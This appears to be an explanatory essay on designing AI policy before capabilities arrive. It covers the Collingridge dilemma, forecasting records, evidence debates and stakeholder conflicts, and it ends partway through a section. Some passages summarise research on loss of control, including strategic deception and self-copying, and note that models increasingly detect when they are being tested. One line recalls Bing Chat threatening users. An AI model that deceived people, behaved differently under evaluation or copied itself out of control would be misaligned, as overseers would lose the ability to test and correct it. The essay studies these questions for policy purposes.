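# Designing AI policy for future capabilities when stakeholders disagree

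## What it means to make rules for AI capabilities that do not yet exist

Anticipatory policy consists of rules or institutions that people set up for a capability or harm they expect but that has not yet occurred. In 2023, for example, a legislator might have had to decide what a developer must do if one of its artificial intelligence (AI) models becomes able to break into computer systems unaided. The legislator would have had no such break-in to study and no victims to call as witnesses. Experts would have disagreed about when such a model would arrive, and developers would have asked why they should pay for safeguards against something their products could not do. But if the legislature had waited for proof, that proof might have been an attack that shut down a hospital's computers.

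Under reactive regulation, by contrast, governments make rules in response to documented harm. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (Ahern, 2025) describes this pattern in cryptocurrency regulation. Before 2017, regulators thought the underlying technology was too immature to need rules. Some changed their minds after a rush of initial coin offerings, in which ventures raised money by selling new digital tokens. After the trading platform FTX collapsed in late 2022 and a court convicted its founder of fraud, many regulators concluded that they could no longer leave the sector alone.

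### How the two kinds of rule differ

| | Anticipatory policy | Reactive regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the rule | A forecast, a trend or a laboratory result | A documented harm, often a scandal or disaster |
| What evidence supports it | Tests on present systems, expert judgement, analogies with other technologies | Accident records, court cases, statistics, testimony |
| Whether anyone can identify the affected people | Seldom for the future victims; usually for the companies that will pay | Usually for both |
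| Who bears the burden of proof | Advocates of the rule, who must show that the harm is likely enough to justify the cost | Opponents of the rule, who must explain why the harm will not recur |
| How lawmakers revise the rule | At reviews fixed in advance, or when forecasts and test results change | After the next harm, or after complaints about cost |

The table row on affected people explains much of the politics. A company knows today that a testing requirement will cost it money, and it can send someone to the hearing. The people the requirement would protect do not yet know that it would protect them, which is one reason stakeholders' interests conflict so sharply over such rules. The burden of proof can also shift once a rule is in force. Advocates have to persuade the legislature that a danger is real, but the law may then require each developer to show that its model is safe enough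 to release.

Anticipatory policy is easy to confuse with adaptive regulation, which means rules that include a procedure for revising them as evidence arrives. "Adaptive" describes what happens to a rule after lawmakers adopt it, so either kind of rule in the table can be adaptive. The OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies) draws a similar line between adaptation, which deals with surprises in a familiar world, and anticipation, which prepares for an unfamiliar one and tries to shape it.

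The precautionary principle concerns how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions forbid a new technology until its developers have proved it harmless. Anticipatory policy need not restrict anything, however. A legislature can also act before any harm occurs by funding a laboratory to test future models or by deciding in advance who will be liable for a break-in.

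One law can combine these approaches. Suppose the legislator's bill passed in 2023 and required a developer whose model breaks into an outside system to tell a regulator within three days, keep its logs and withdraw the model until the regulator has examined them. Lawmakers would have written these duties before anyone had suffered the harm, but the duties would apply only once someone had. They would do little for the first victim, but the regulator could respond faster afterwards because it would already have the powers it needed. They would also cost companies little while nothing went wrong, so the bill might pass more easily than one that required testing every model before release. The law would be adaptive too if it required the regulator to reconsider the three-day limit every two years.

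A law prompted by a known harm can also be designed to cover future ones. *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021), from the London policy institute Chatham House, cites the European Union's proposals for online platforms and the United Kingdom's plans for an online safety bill. Both responded to existing harms, such as disinformation and hate speech. But the EU combined fixed legal duties of transparency with codes of conduct that it could update fairly easily, and the UK aimed its rules at companies' procedures more than at particular content, so that they could apply to kinds of content that had not yet appeared.

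### The Collingridge dilemma

The legislator's predicament is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England and described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, a society must know that the technology has them or will have them, and it must be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. In a technology's early years, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling, 2018).

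A technology becomes harder to control as people and businesses come to depend on it. While a model is still in training, a government that demands a change to it inconveniences one company. Two years later, banks may have built their fraud checks on the model, and programmers may have stopped learning to work without it. Both would then have good reason to resist the change, because it would disrupt their work. Ahern cites the large internet platforms as a case where governments waited and then found control very difficult.

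Much of Collingridge's book proposes ways round the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly and engage far less with the remedies. The best-known remedy is corrigibility, or how easily people can discover that a decision was wrong and reverse it. Collingridge also advised societies to keep several technical options open so that they never depend on one, to prefer technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, to manage how a technology becomes entrenched, and to make experts less dogmatic. Collingridge favoured systems of many small units because they are easier to correct than systems of a few very large units with specialised and expensive infrastructure. Advanced AI does not fit this advice well, because a small number of companies train it in very large data centres.

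The short statement of the dilemma also overstates how little decision-makers can know early on. As Genus and Stirling read Collingridge, decision-makers can avoid big mistakes by drawing on what they know about similar decisions, even when they know little about the particular technology. The legislator of 2023 could not have observed a model breaking into a bank, but could have learned from decades of malicious software how quickly intrusions spread and how reluctant companies are to admit to them. Such knowledge is a stronger argument for a reporting duty than for a limit on the models themselves. Writers on AI describe a closely related "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until action may come too late.

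### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law. Chatham House takes the idea from the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who in 2011 described legal and ethical oversight as falling further behind science and technology. Marchant blamed political inertia and the public's appetite for new products. Chatham House adds that private companies now develop most of the technology, so officials often lack the expertise to understand it. A law may then be out of date on the day it takes effect.

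A parliament that could legislate overnight would avoid the pacing problem but still face the Collingridge dilemma. It would have to choose between acting early, when it knew too little, and acting later, when change was too difficult.

Measurements of AI progress give a sense of the size of the gap. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, uses a quantity called the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are largely in software. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a bill takes two years to pass from first draft to entry into force, and if the trend holds throughout, the growth in that period is

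2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2^6.7 ≈ 100.

So the models in use when the law took effect would handle tasks about a hundred times as long as those handled by the models its drafters had in mind. The estimated pace has also changed. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, based partly on a different set of tasks. At that rate, task length would grow only about thirteenfold in two years, so a legislature that had planned on the older figure would have underestimated the growth by a factor of nearly eight.

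In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out, from the available data, that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Even a small error matters to lawmakers looking two years ahead, because it compounds. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by 10%, the hundredfold increase could be anywhere from about 67-fold to about 170-fold.

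Multiples of task length are also hard to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in task length does not imply a hundredfold increase in ability, and still less in danger, since a time horizon on software tasks does not measure harm. Legislators can more safely draw the modest inference that a statute describing the models of its drafting year will probably be out of date by the time anyone has to obey it.

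Regulating sooner is only a partial answer. Ahern observes that regulating too early may stifle a technology and scare off its investors, while regulating too late may strand investments that companies have already made. Old rules that stay in place during the delay may also favour established firms.

### Anticipatory governance

Scholars and official advisers have tried to equip governments for this position. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), by David Guston of Arizona State University, is the most widely cited account and grew out of work on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. It defines anticipatory governance as a society-wide capacity to act on many kinds of input and to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Governance here is broader than policy because it includes laboratories and public debate as well as law.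 Guston's answer to Collingridge is that, since nobody can know a technology's effects early, a society should build its ability to notice and respond before the technology becomes hard to change.

Guston divides the capacity into foresight, engagement and integration. At the nanotechnology centre at Arizona State, which Guston described in an earlier article, foresight meant working out several plausible future scenarios, engagement meant bringing members of the public into deliberation about them, and integration meant having social scientists and humanities scholars work alongside the scientists and engineers. The three depend on each other because scenarios give the public something to discuss but can change laboratory work only if they reach the laboratory.

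Critics told Guston that nanotechnology was too ill-defined to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars who worked so closely with scientists would become complicit in the scientists' overconfidence. The objection about public ignorance is weaker for AI, which many people use at work and at home. But working closely with AI developers raises a greater concern, because the people who best understand the most advanced models often work for the companies that sell them. Guston concluded that anticipatory governance may not be a complete solution, but that it can give a voice to people whom earlier decisions left out.

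The OECD has turned similar ideas into a framework for governments. In *Steering AI's Future* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal apply its five elements to AI:

- Guiding values are principles that governments and developers agree on before they argue about particular rules. The OECD AI Principles, which 42 countries adopted in 2019 and which the OECD updated in May 2024, are the example closest to hand.
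- Strategic intelligence is the systematic gathering of information about what may be coming. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses machine learning to find and classify reports of AI incidents in the international press. Perset and colleagues concede that a monitor which relies on the press alone probably gives an incomplete and possibly unrepresentative picture.
- Stakeholder engagement brings in the people with an interest in a technology while they can still influence decisions. The OECD, for instance, held a public consultation on how to classify AI systems by their potential effects on people and the planet.
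- Agile regulation covers rules and experiments that officials can adjust quickly. In October 2023 a Singaporean authority opened a regulatory sandbox for generative AI, that is, a controlled setting in which companies try out products under a regulator's eye. Sandboxes commonly last about six months and waive certain legal requirements, and regulators use the results to judge whether existing law needs to change.
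- International co-operation matters because models cross borders. At a summit in the United Kingdom in 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the safety of advanced AI.

The OECD's shorter companion piece, *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies*, presents the elements as a route to rules that last. The examples show that governments are doing these things, but not that the resulting rules were better. That is hard to find out, because a harm that good foresight prevented leaves no record. Ahern lists evaluation among the unsolved problems of anticipatory governance and notes that many governments that profess it have so far produced little that is tangible. Foresight does not have to end in a law, and Ahern expects that its first product will quite often be money and trained staff for an issue that is not yet ready for rules.

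### The people and conditions in a rule

A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a rule or be affected by it, whether or not they help make it. Perset and colleagues include suppliers of data and computing, firms that build and run AI systems, users, and other people affected by these systems. In a multistakeholder process, companies, civil society, experts and governments all help shape a rule. Their influence depends on the type of process. In a consultation, the body that asks for views usually keeps the final decision, while in a collaboration the participants share it.

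A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and developers can build it into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so an unchanged model can lose that status as better ones appear. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A trigger is the measurable condition that brings a duty into force, such as an amount of computing, a test result or a level of harm. The legislator of 2023 could have tied the duties on break-ins to any of these. A developer can calculate training compute before the model is finished, but compute only indirectly indicates whether the model can break into computer systems. A test of hacking skill measures that ability more directly, provided that someone runs it and that it is hard enough. An actual break-in is the hardest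 evidence to dispute, but it comes only after someone has been harmed.

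## Acting early or waiting for evidence

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the evidence dilemma arises because AI capabilities change faster than people can collect and assess evidence about their effects on society. They warn that a government that acts too early may entrench an ineffective or even harmful rule. More than 100 experts worked on the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and the report recommends no particular policy.

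Deciding whether to act early or wait for evidence is harder for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, so a government that legislates on deepfake fraud can point to victims. For harms from future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, and experts draw very different conclusions from it. Some contributors to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) thought such risks were decades away, while others thought AI could cause severe public safety dangers within a few years.

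Developers have faced the dilemma too. In 2025 several tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, without waiting for proof of the danger. Early action is easier to reverse for a company, which can drop a safeguard at any time, than for a legislature, which has to pass another statute.

### The argument for early rules

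The case for acting early has four premises:

1. Some of the harms that AI might cause are very large or hard to reverse.
2. Law changes more slowly than the technology.
3. People can foresee enough about a coming capability to aim a rule at it.
4. Lawmakers can correct an early rule that turns out to be wrong.

If all four premises are true, a mistaken rule does harm until lawmakers repeal it, but a mistaken delay may cause a loss that no later law can reverse. The argument needs every premise. If AI harms were small and reversible, governments could learn from accidents, as they did with many earlier technologies. If lawmakers could keep up with AI, they could wait and still act in time. If they couldn't tell what a rule should target, it wouldn't prevent the harm, and if they couldn't correct it later, acting early would be as much of a gamble as waiting.

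### Large and irreversible harms

The first premise is easiest to defend for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall such a model once it is released. Users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of other models, and can run it without a company monitoring them. A duty to withdraw a model after a break-in, like the one in the invented bill of 2023, would achieve little against copies on thousands of private computers. A government worried about a dangerous open-weight model therefore has to act before release or prepare for the consequences.

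The evidence is much thinner for the most drastic harm, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored high on the last test, and the two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The reviewers judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The evidence was weak even though they had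 picked studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

A sceptic can fairly conclude that nobody has shown this harm to be likely. Uuk and colleagues answer that researchers may have no responsible way to get strong evidence about the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet and resist removal would have to let it try. The studies also covered models available up to mid-2025, which were a generation behind the best ones when the review appeared. One would therefore expect weak evidence whether or not the danger is real.

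This answer is awkward for advocates of early rules, because if no responsible experiment could confirm the danger, it is hard to say which experiment would persuade a government to drop a rule against it. Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in better tests and warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence. Their findings support funding research on loss of control more than they support strict limits to prevent it.

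### Whether the law is too slow

The pacing problem looks less severe if one measures technology by how quickly people put AI models to use rather than by what the best models can do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. A hospital that wants an AI system to choose treatments must test it, train its staff and work out who is liable for errors. This takes years, which gives lawmakers time to respond.

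But many uses have no such gatekeeper. Bengio and colleagues report that people adopted AI faster than the personal computer, and that at least 700 million were using leading systems every week. People who want to misuse a model don't need an institution's permission either. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The second premise is therefore strong for misuse and consumer products, and a government can act early on those. The premise is weak for harms that depend on cautious institutions changing how they work, so a government can take more time over them.

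### The record of AI forecasts

The third premise requires some ability to predict what is coming. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

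| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
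| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major unsolved mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on national income and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd forecast higher scores than most on the two tests in the table, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons for his earlier errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one in case the faster pace did not last. Second, he misread how scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, scores take as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a test with very low scores may be only a few doublings from solved.

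At least one prominent forecast erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicted AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would be earning in September 2026. It put the figure at $38 billion a year, while Anthropic, by Todd's figures, was earning around $65 billion.

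The record strengthens the case for legislatures to start early, since one that had timed its work by the consensus forecast would usually have been late. The record is less useful for deciding what the rule should contain, because legislators cannot tell from a mathematics test score who will be hurt or how. Forecasters did best on the economy, where they expected little to happen, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that effects lag behind capabilities. The record also covers only eighteen months, during a period of unusually fast progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) cites OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from a plateau to a sharp acceleration, and the OECD thought there was too little evidence to rule any of them out.

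The successes may not carry over to every kind of work, either. Mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, dominate Todd's list. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading AI agents.

Advocates of early rules can reply that legislators do not need to know when a capability will arrive. Xavier proposes rules that take effect when a stated capability or pattern of incidents appears. Drafters then have to foresee the kind of capability but not its timing. This is a good but partial reply, because the trigger still depends on detecting the capability. Training compute has become a less complete guide to capability, because developers now get much of their improvement from refining a model after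 its initial training and from letting it use more computing power to answer each question.

Tests of the capability itself can also be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Uuk and colleagues rated a related property, situational awareness, as "weakly implausible" based on the studies they reviewed. The rating became "highly implausible" with stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring. If specialists cannot agree whether models have this ability, a statute should not depend on a single test of it.

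### Entrenched mistakes and lost innovation

Lawmakers often leave bad rules in place, even though they can amend or repeal them. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) makes a general case against rules that sort AI systems into risk categories in advance. Companies may respond by splitting a product into parts that each fall below the threshold, rebranding it, or passing the risky step to a customer whom the regulator does not watch. Harm then moves somewhere less visible while the official record shows better compliance. Paz also argues that small adjustments may not undo an arrangement once institutions have built routines around it.

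Suppose a 2023 law had required every large model to undergo one particular safety test. By 2026, auditors would be selling the test, companies would employ people to pass it, and a large developer might have noticed that smaller rivals could not afford it. All of them would have reasons to keep the test even after it had stopped detecting anything useful. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, applied to the rule instead of the technology. Legislators could easily have changed the test in 2023, but they did not yet know it was a poor one.

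The second and fourth premises are also in tension. If a legislature is too slow to respond to a new capability, it will probably be too slow to repair its own mistakes. Advocates of early rules can address this in two ways. The statute can expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, so that delay ends the rule instead of preserving it. Or it can let a regulator revise the details. Xavier recommends that public bodies review their own AI controls every three or six months, a pace that few parliaments could match. But a regulator with the power to revise rules must have the expertise to use it well, and companies will lobby the regulator instead of the legislature.

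Paz's argument is theoretical, and Paz documents no case in which an AI law displaced a harm. Paz wants governments to simulate a rule before adopting it, watch how companies adapt, and revise it repeatedly, but does not recommend waiting. This supports early rules that are modest and adaptable over confident ones.

Lost innovation is harder to see than a bad rule. A patient who would have benefited from a product that nobody built does not know it and cannot complain to a legislator. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. If they are right about the cars, every year of delay leads to deaths and injuries that self-driving cars would have prevented, and a government that counted only the harms of new technology would miss them. These examples show that caution can do harm, but they concern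 existing products and don't show how much innovation an early rule on frontier models would prevent. That must depend heavily on the rule, since a ban on training large models would prevent far more than a duty to report accidents.

### Preparing without a forecast

Kapoor and colleagues propose putting more effort into resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controls on developers will be enough. They regard alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as one of many defences, and resilience as the most neglected of them. For Bengio and colleagues, resilience includes stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to unfamiliar threats.

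Resilience depends less on forecasts than restrictions do. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack whether the attacker is a person or a model, and whether the attack comes in 2027 or 2035. It must pay for the copies before the attack, so resilience is a form of early action even though it restricts nobody. Resilience is a weaker answer to harms too large for any society to absorb. Bengio and colleagues treat it as one layer of defence, needed because other safeguards will sometimes fail.

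Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform the institutions that slow AI down. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing itself could become faster and more efficient, for instance through computer simulation, instead of treating trials as a fixed limit on progress, as is common. The same question applies to regulators. An agency that could test a model in a week and amend a rule in a month would have less reason to act on a forecast, because it could wait longer for evidence. But building such an agency takes years, so the work would have to start before the need for it was obvious.

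### Demands for more evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives examples of the many people, with different interests, who have asked for stronger evidence before governments act. In 2024 the US representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposed a California AI safety bill, saying there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing law until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy".

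Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of its causes. Researchers also study what they can measure, so they catch openly abusive statements about a group more easily than subtle associations. Unprecedented failures leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before it broke apart during launch in 1986. Many of the researchers also work for, or receive funding from, the companies that regulation would affect.

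Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies asked for more research for decades to delay regulation. The comparison shows that a call for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it includes only dangers that turned out to be real, not false alarms. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of Bommasani's group of 17 had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Those ties are relevant, but they do not refute the group's argument.

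The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper all helped write the 2026 safety report. Bommasani's group asked for strong evidence before *highly committal* policy, and Casper and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive limits, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these can produce the missing evidence.

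Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registers of frontier models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and duties to report incidents. Without such duties, companies have a reason to keep quiet even internally, because an engineer's written warning may later help a plaintiff win a lawsuit. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government AI safety institute.

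Developers may object that the paperwork is a burden, but Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies had already promised to do the most demanding parts. This answer applies less to small companies that had made no such promises, though a threshold based on training compute or cost would exempt most of them. If the threshold includes a company by mistake, that company fills in some unnecessary forms, which is a much smaller mistake than banning a harmless product.

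Another objection is that reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and informing such decisions is the purpose of evidence. Paz's worry about compliance without control is more troubling, because a company can file flawless reports about a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues would let the public read redacted versions and let courts compare a company's records with those of its competitors. This should deter uninformative reports if someone has the time and skill to read them.

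### A worked comparison

Suppose, for example, that a dangerous capability has a 20% chance of arriving and would cause 100 units of harm if nobody acted. The expected harm is 20 units. A rule against it would cause a loss of 6 units, including the value of lost innovation.

A government that imposes the rule early pays the 6 whether or not the capability arrives, and prevents 50% of the harm. If it waits, it pays only in the 20% of cases where the capability arrives, but the rule comes too late to prevent more than 10% of the harm. The government could instead pass a reporting law now, at a cost of 1, and add the rule if the capability arrives. The later rule would then prevent 40% of the harm, because officials would already know which companies had the capability and what had gone wrong.

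| Policy | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rule | 50% of 20 = 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Wait, then impose the rule | 10% of 20 = 2 | 20% of 6 = 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Report first, then impose the rule | 40% of 20 = 8 | 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 | +5.8 |

On these figures, reporting first is the better option. It prevents slightly less harm than the early rule, but the government avoids the full cost of the rule in the 80% of cases where the capability never arrives.

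The ranking depends on how fast the harm spreads. If it spreads so quickly that the later rule prevents only 20% of it, even with good reports, reporting first prevents harm worth 4 and costs 2.2. Its net benefit falls to +1.8, below the early rule's +4. The two policies have equal net benefits when the later rule prevents 31% of the harm.

The better choice also depends on whether legislators judge the capability correctly. If they misjudge it and the early rule prevents only 20% of the harm, the rule saves 4 and costs 6, for a net of -2, which is worse than doing nothing. If the later rule is also delayed, reporting first is again the better choice, netting +1.8 compared with -2 for the early rule.

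Other changes to the figures correspond to the premises. If the remaining figures stay the same, the early rule has a higher net benefit than reporting first once the harm exceeds 190, or once the chance that the capability arrives exceeds about 31%. The early rule also does better if it is easy to correct. If the government can repeal it as soon as it becomes clear that the capability is not coming, and this saves half the cost in those cases, the expected cost drops from 6 to 3.6 and the net benefit rises to +6.4, which is higher than for reporting first. If lost innovation doubles the cost of the rule to 12, the early rule nets -2 and reporting first still nets +4.6.

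A real legislature would have to estimate all these numbers, and Todd's record suggests which way it might err. Forecasters who underestimate progress tend to set the chance of arrival within a given period too low and to overestimate how much time a later rule would have to work. These errors make both waiting and reporting first look better than they are. But the same forecasters may be just as wrong about what form the danger will take, and that error makes the early rule look better than it is.

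## Who has a stake in future AI rules and why their interests conflict

The costs and benefits of AI rules fall on different people, although the comparison of early and late rules added them up as though one government bore them all. A rule can be worth having overall and still leave some people worse off. Whether a legislature adopts it depends partly on who those people are and how well they can organise.

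### What each group could gain or lose

| Group | Possible gains from rules on future AI | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Public trust, one standard in place of many, a barrier to smaller rivals | Money, speed, trade secrets, control over when to release a model |
| Open-weight developers | Legal protection for publishing models | The ability to publish at all, if a rule requires control over a model after release |
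| Businesses that use models | Tested products, clear liability | Low prices, quick access to new models |
| Workers | Notice of changes, retraining, a share of the gains | Jobs and pay that delayed products would have created |
| Consumers | Safer products, compensation for harm | Useful services that arrive late or never |
| Security agencies | Early sight of new models, warning of attacks | Freedom to use AI themselves, a lead over rival states |
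| Campaigners on present harms | Remedies for people whom AI already hurts | Lawmakers' attention, if future dangers absorb it |
| Campaigners on catastrophic risk | Tests and limits before a dangerous capability arrives | Lawmakers' attention, if present harms absorb it |
| Countries that build no frontier models | A say in standards, help in building expertise | Access to models, if other countries restrict exports |
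| People not yet born | Protection from irreversible harm | The benefits of discoveries that a rule delays |

Many people belong to several stakeholder groups. A programmer may use AI every day, fear losing work to it, and own shares in its developer through a pension fund.

Frontier developers have the most discretion to lose from new rules. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. But developers' interests also differ from one another. If a law required developers to monitor how people use their models, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply at some expense, but an open-weight developer could not, because its users run the model on their own computers.

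Countries that build no frontier models often have reason to side with the open-weight developers. They can adapt a downloaded model to local needs and keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot cut them off. They saw the risk of being cut off in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). But these countries are also more exposed when someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, since many have little capacity to deal with misuse.

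Security agencies want to know what a model can do before an enemy does, and they want to use it themselves. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two presidential actions that reflect these aims. An order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the scheme, and the government's standards institute is only consulted. Three days later, the president told agencies in a memorandum to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

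Workers face more uncertainty about their stake. The UN panel cites one study in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, and a Danish study that found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A young programmer in the United States could therefore reasonably want different rules from one in Denmark.

Campaigners focused on existing harms and those focused on catastrophic risk compete for the same hearings and headlines. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and paid less attention to the inequalities and harms that existing systems cause. But the two groups' demands overlap. After a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, five civil society coalitions published a joint statement, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked governments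 to consider bans or moratoria on both mass biometric surveillance and AI that meaningfully helps people make biological or nuclear weapons.

People not yet born cannot vote, sue or answer a consultation, so someone else has to speak for them, and nobody can check whether that person is right. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has asked the UN to commission a paper on "intergenerational reversibility", meaning whether later generations could undo what this one decides. Caution can also work against future generations' interests, for example by delaying a medicine by twenty years.

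### Five sources of conflict

The early rule in the worked comparison costs 6 and halves a 20% chance of a harm of 100. It therefore reduces the expected harm by 10, for a net benefit of 4. Suppose one company pays the whole cost but would bear only a tenth of the harm, with the public bearing the rest.

| Who is judging the rule | Cost counted | Expected harm avoided | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, counting only its own costs and benefits | 6 | 1 | -5 |
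| The public, counting only its own | 0 | 9 | +9 |
| A neutral observer who puts the chance of harm at 20% | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| A neutral observer who puts the chance of harm at 2% | 6 | 1 | -5 |

**Who pays and who benefits.** The company and the public agree about every fact here but disagree about the rule. The company would support it only if it stood to bear more than 60% of the harm. A government could make the company liable for the damage, which would work if the company could afford to pay. Alternatively, the public could pay the company 7 towards the cost, which would leave each of them with a net gain of 2.

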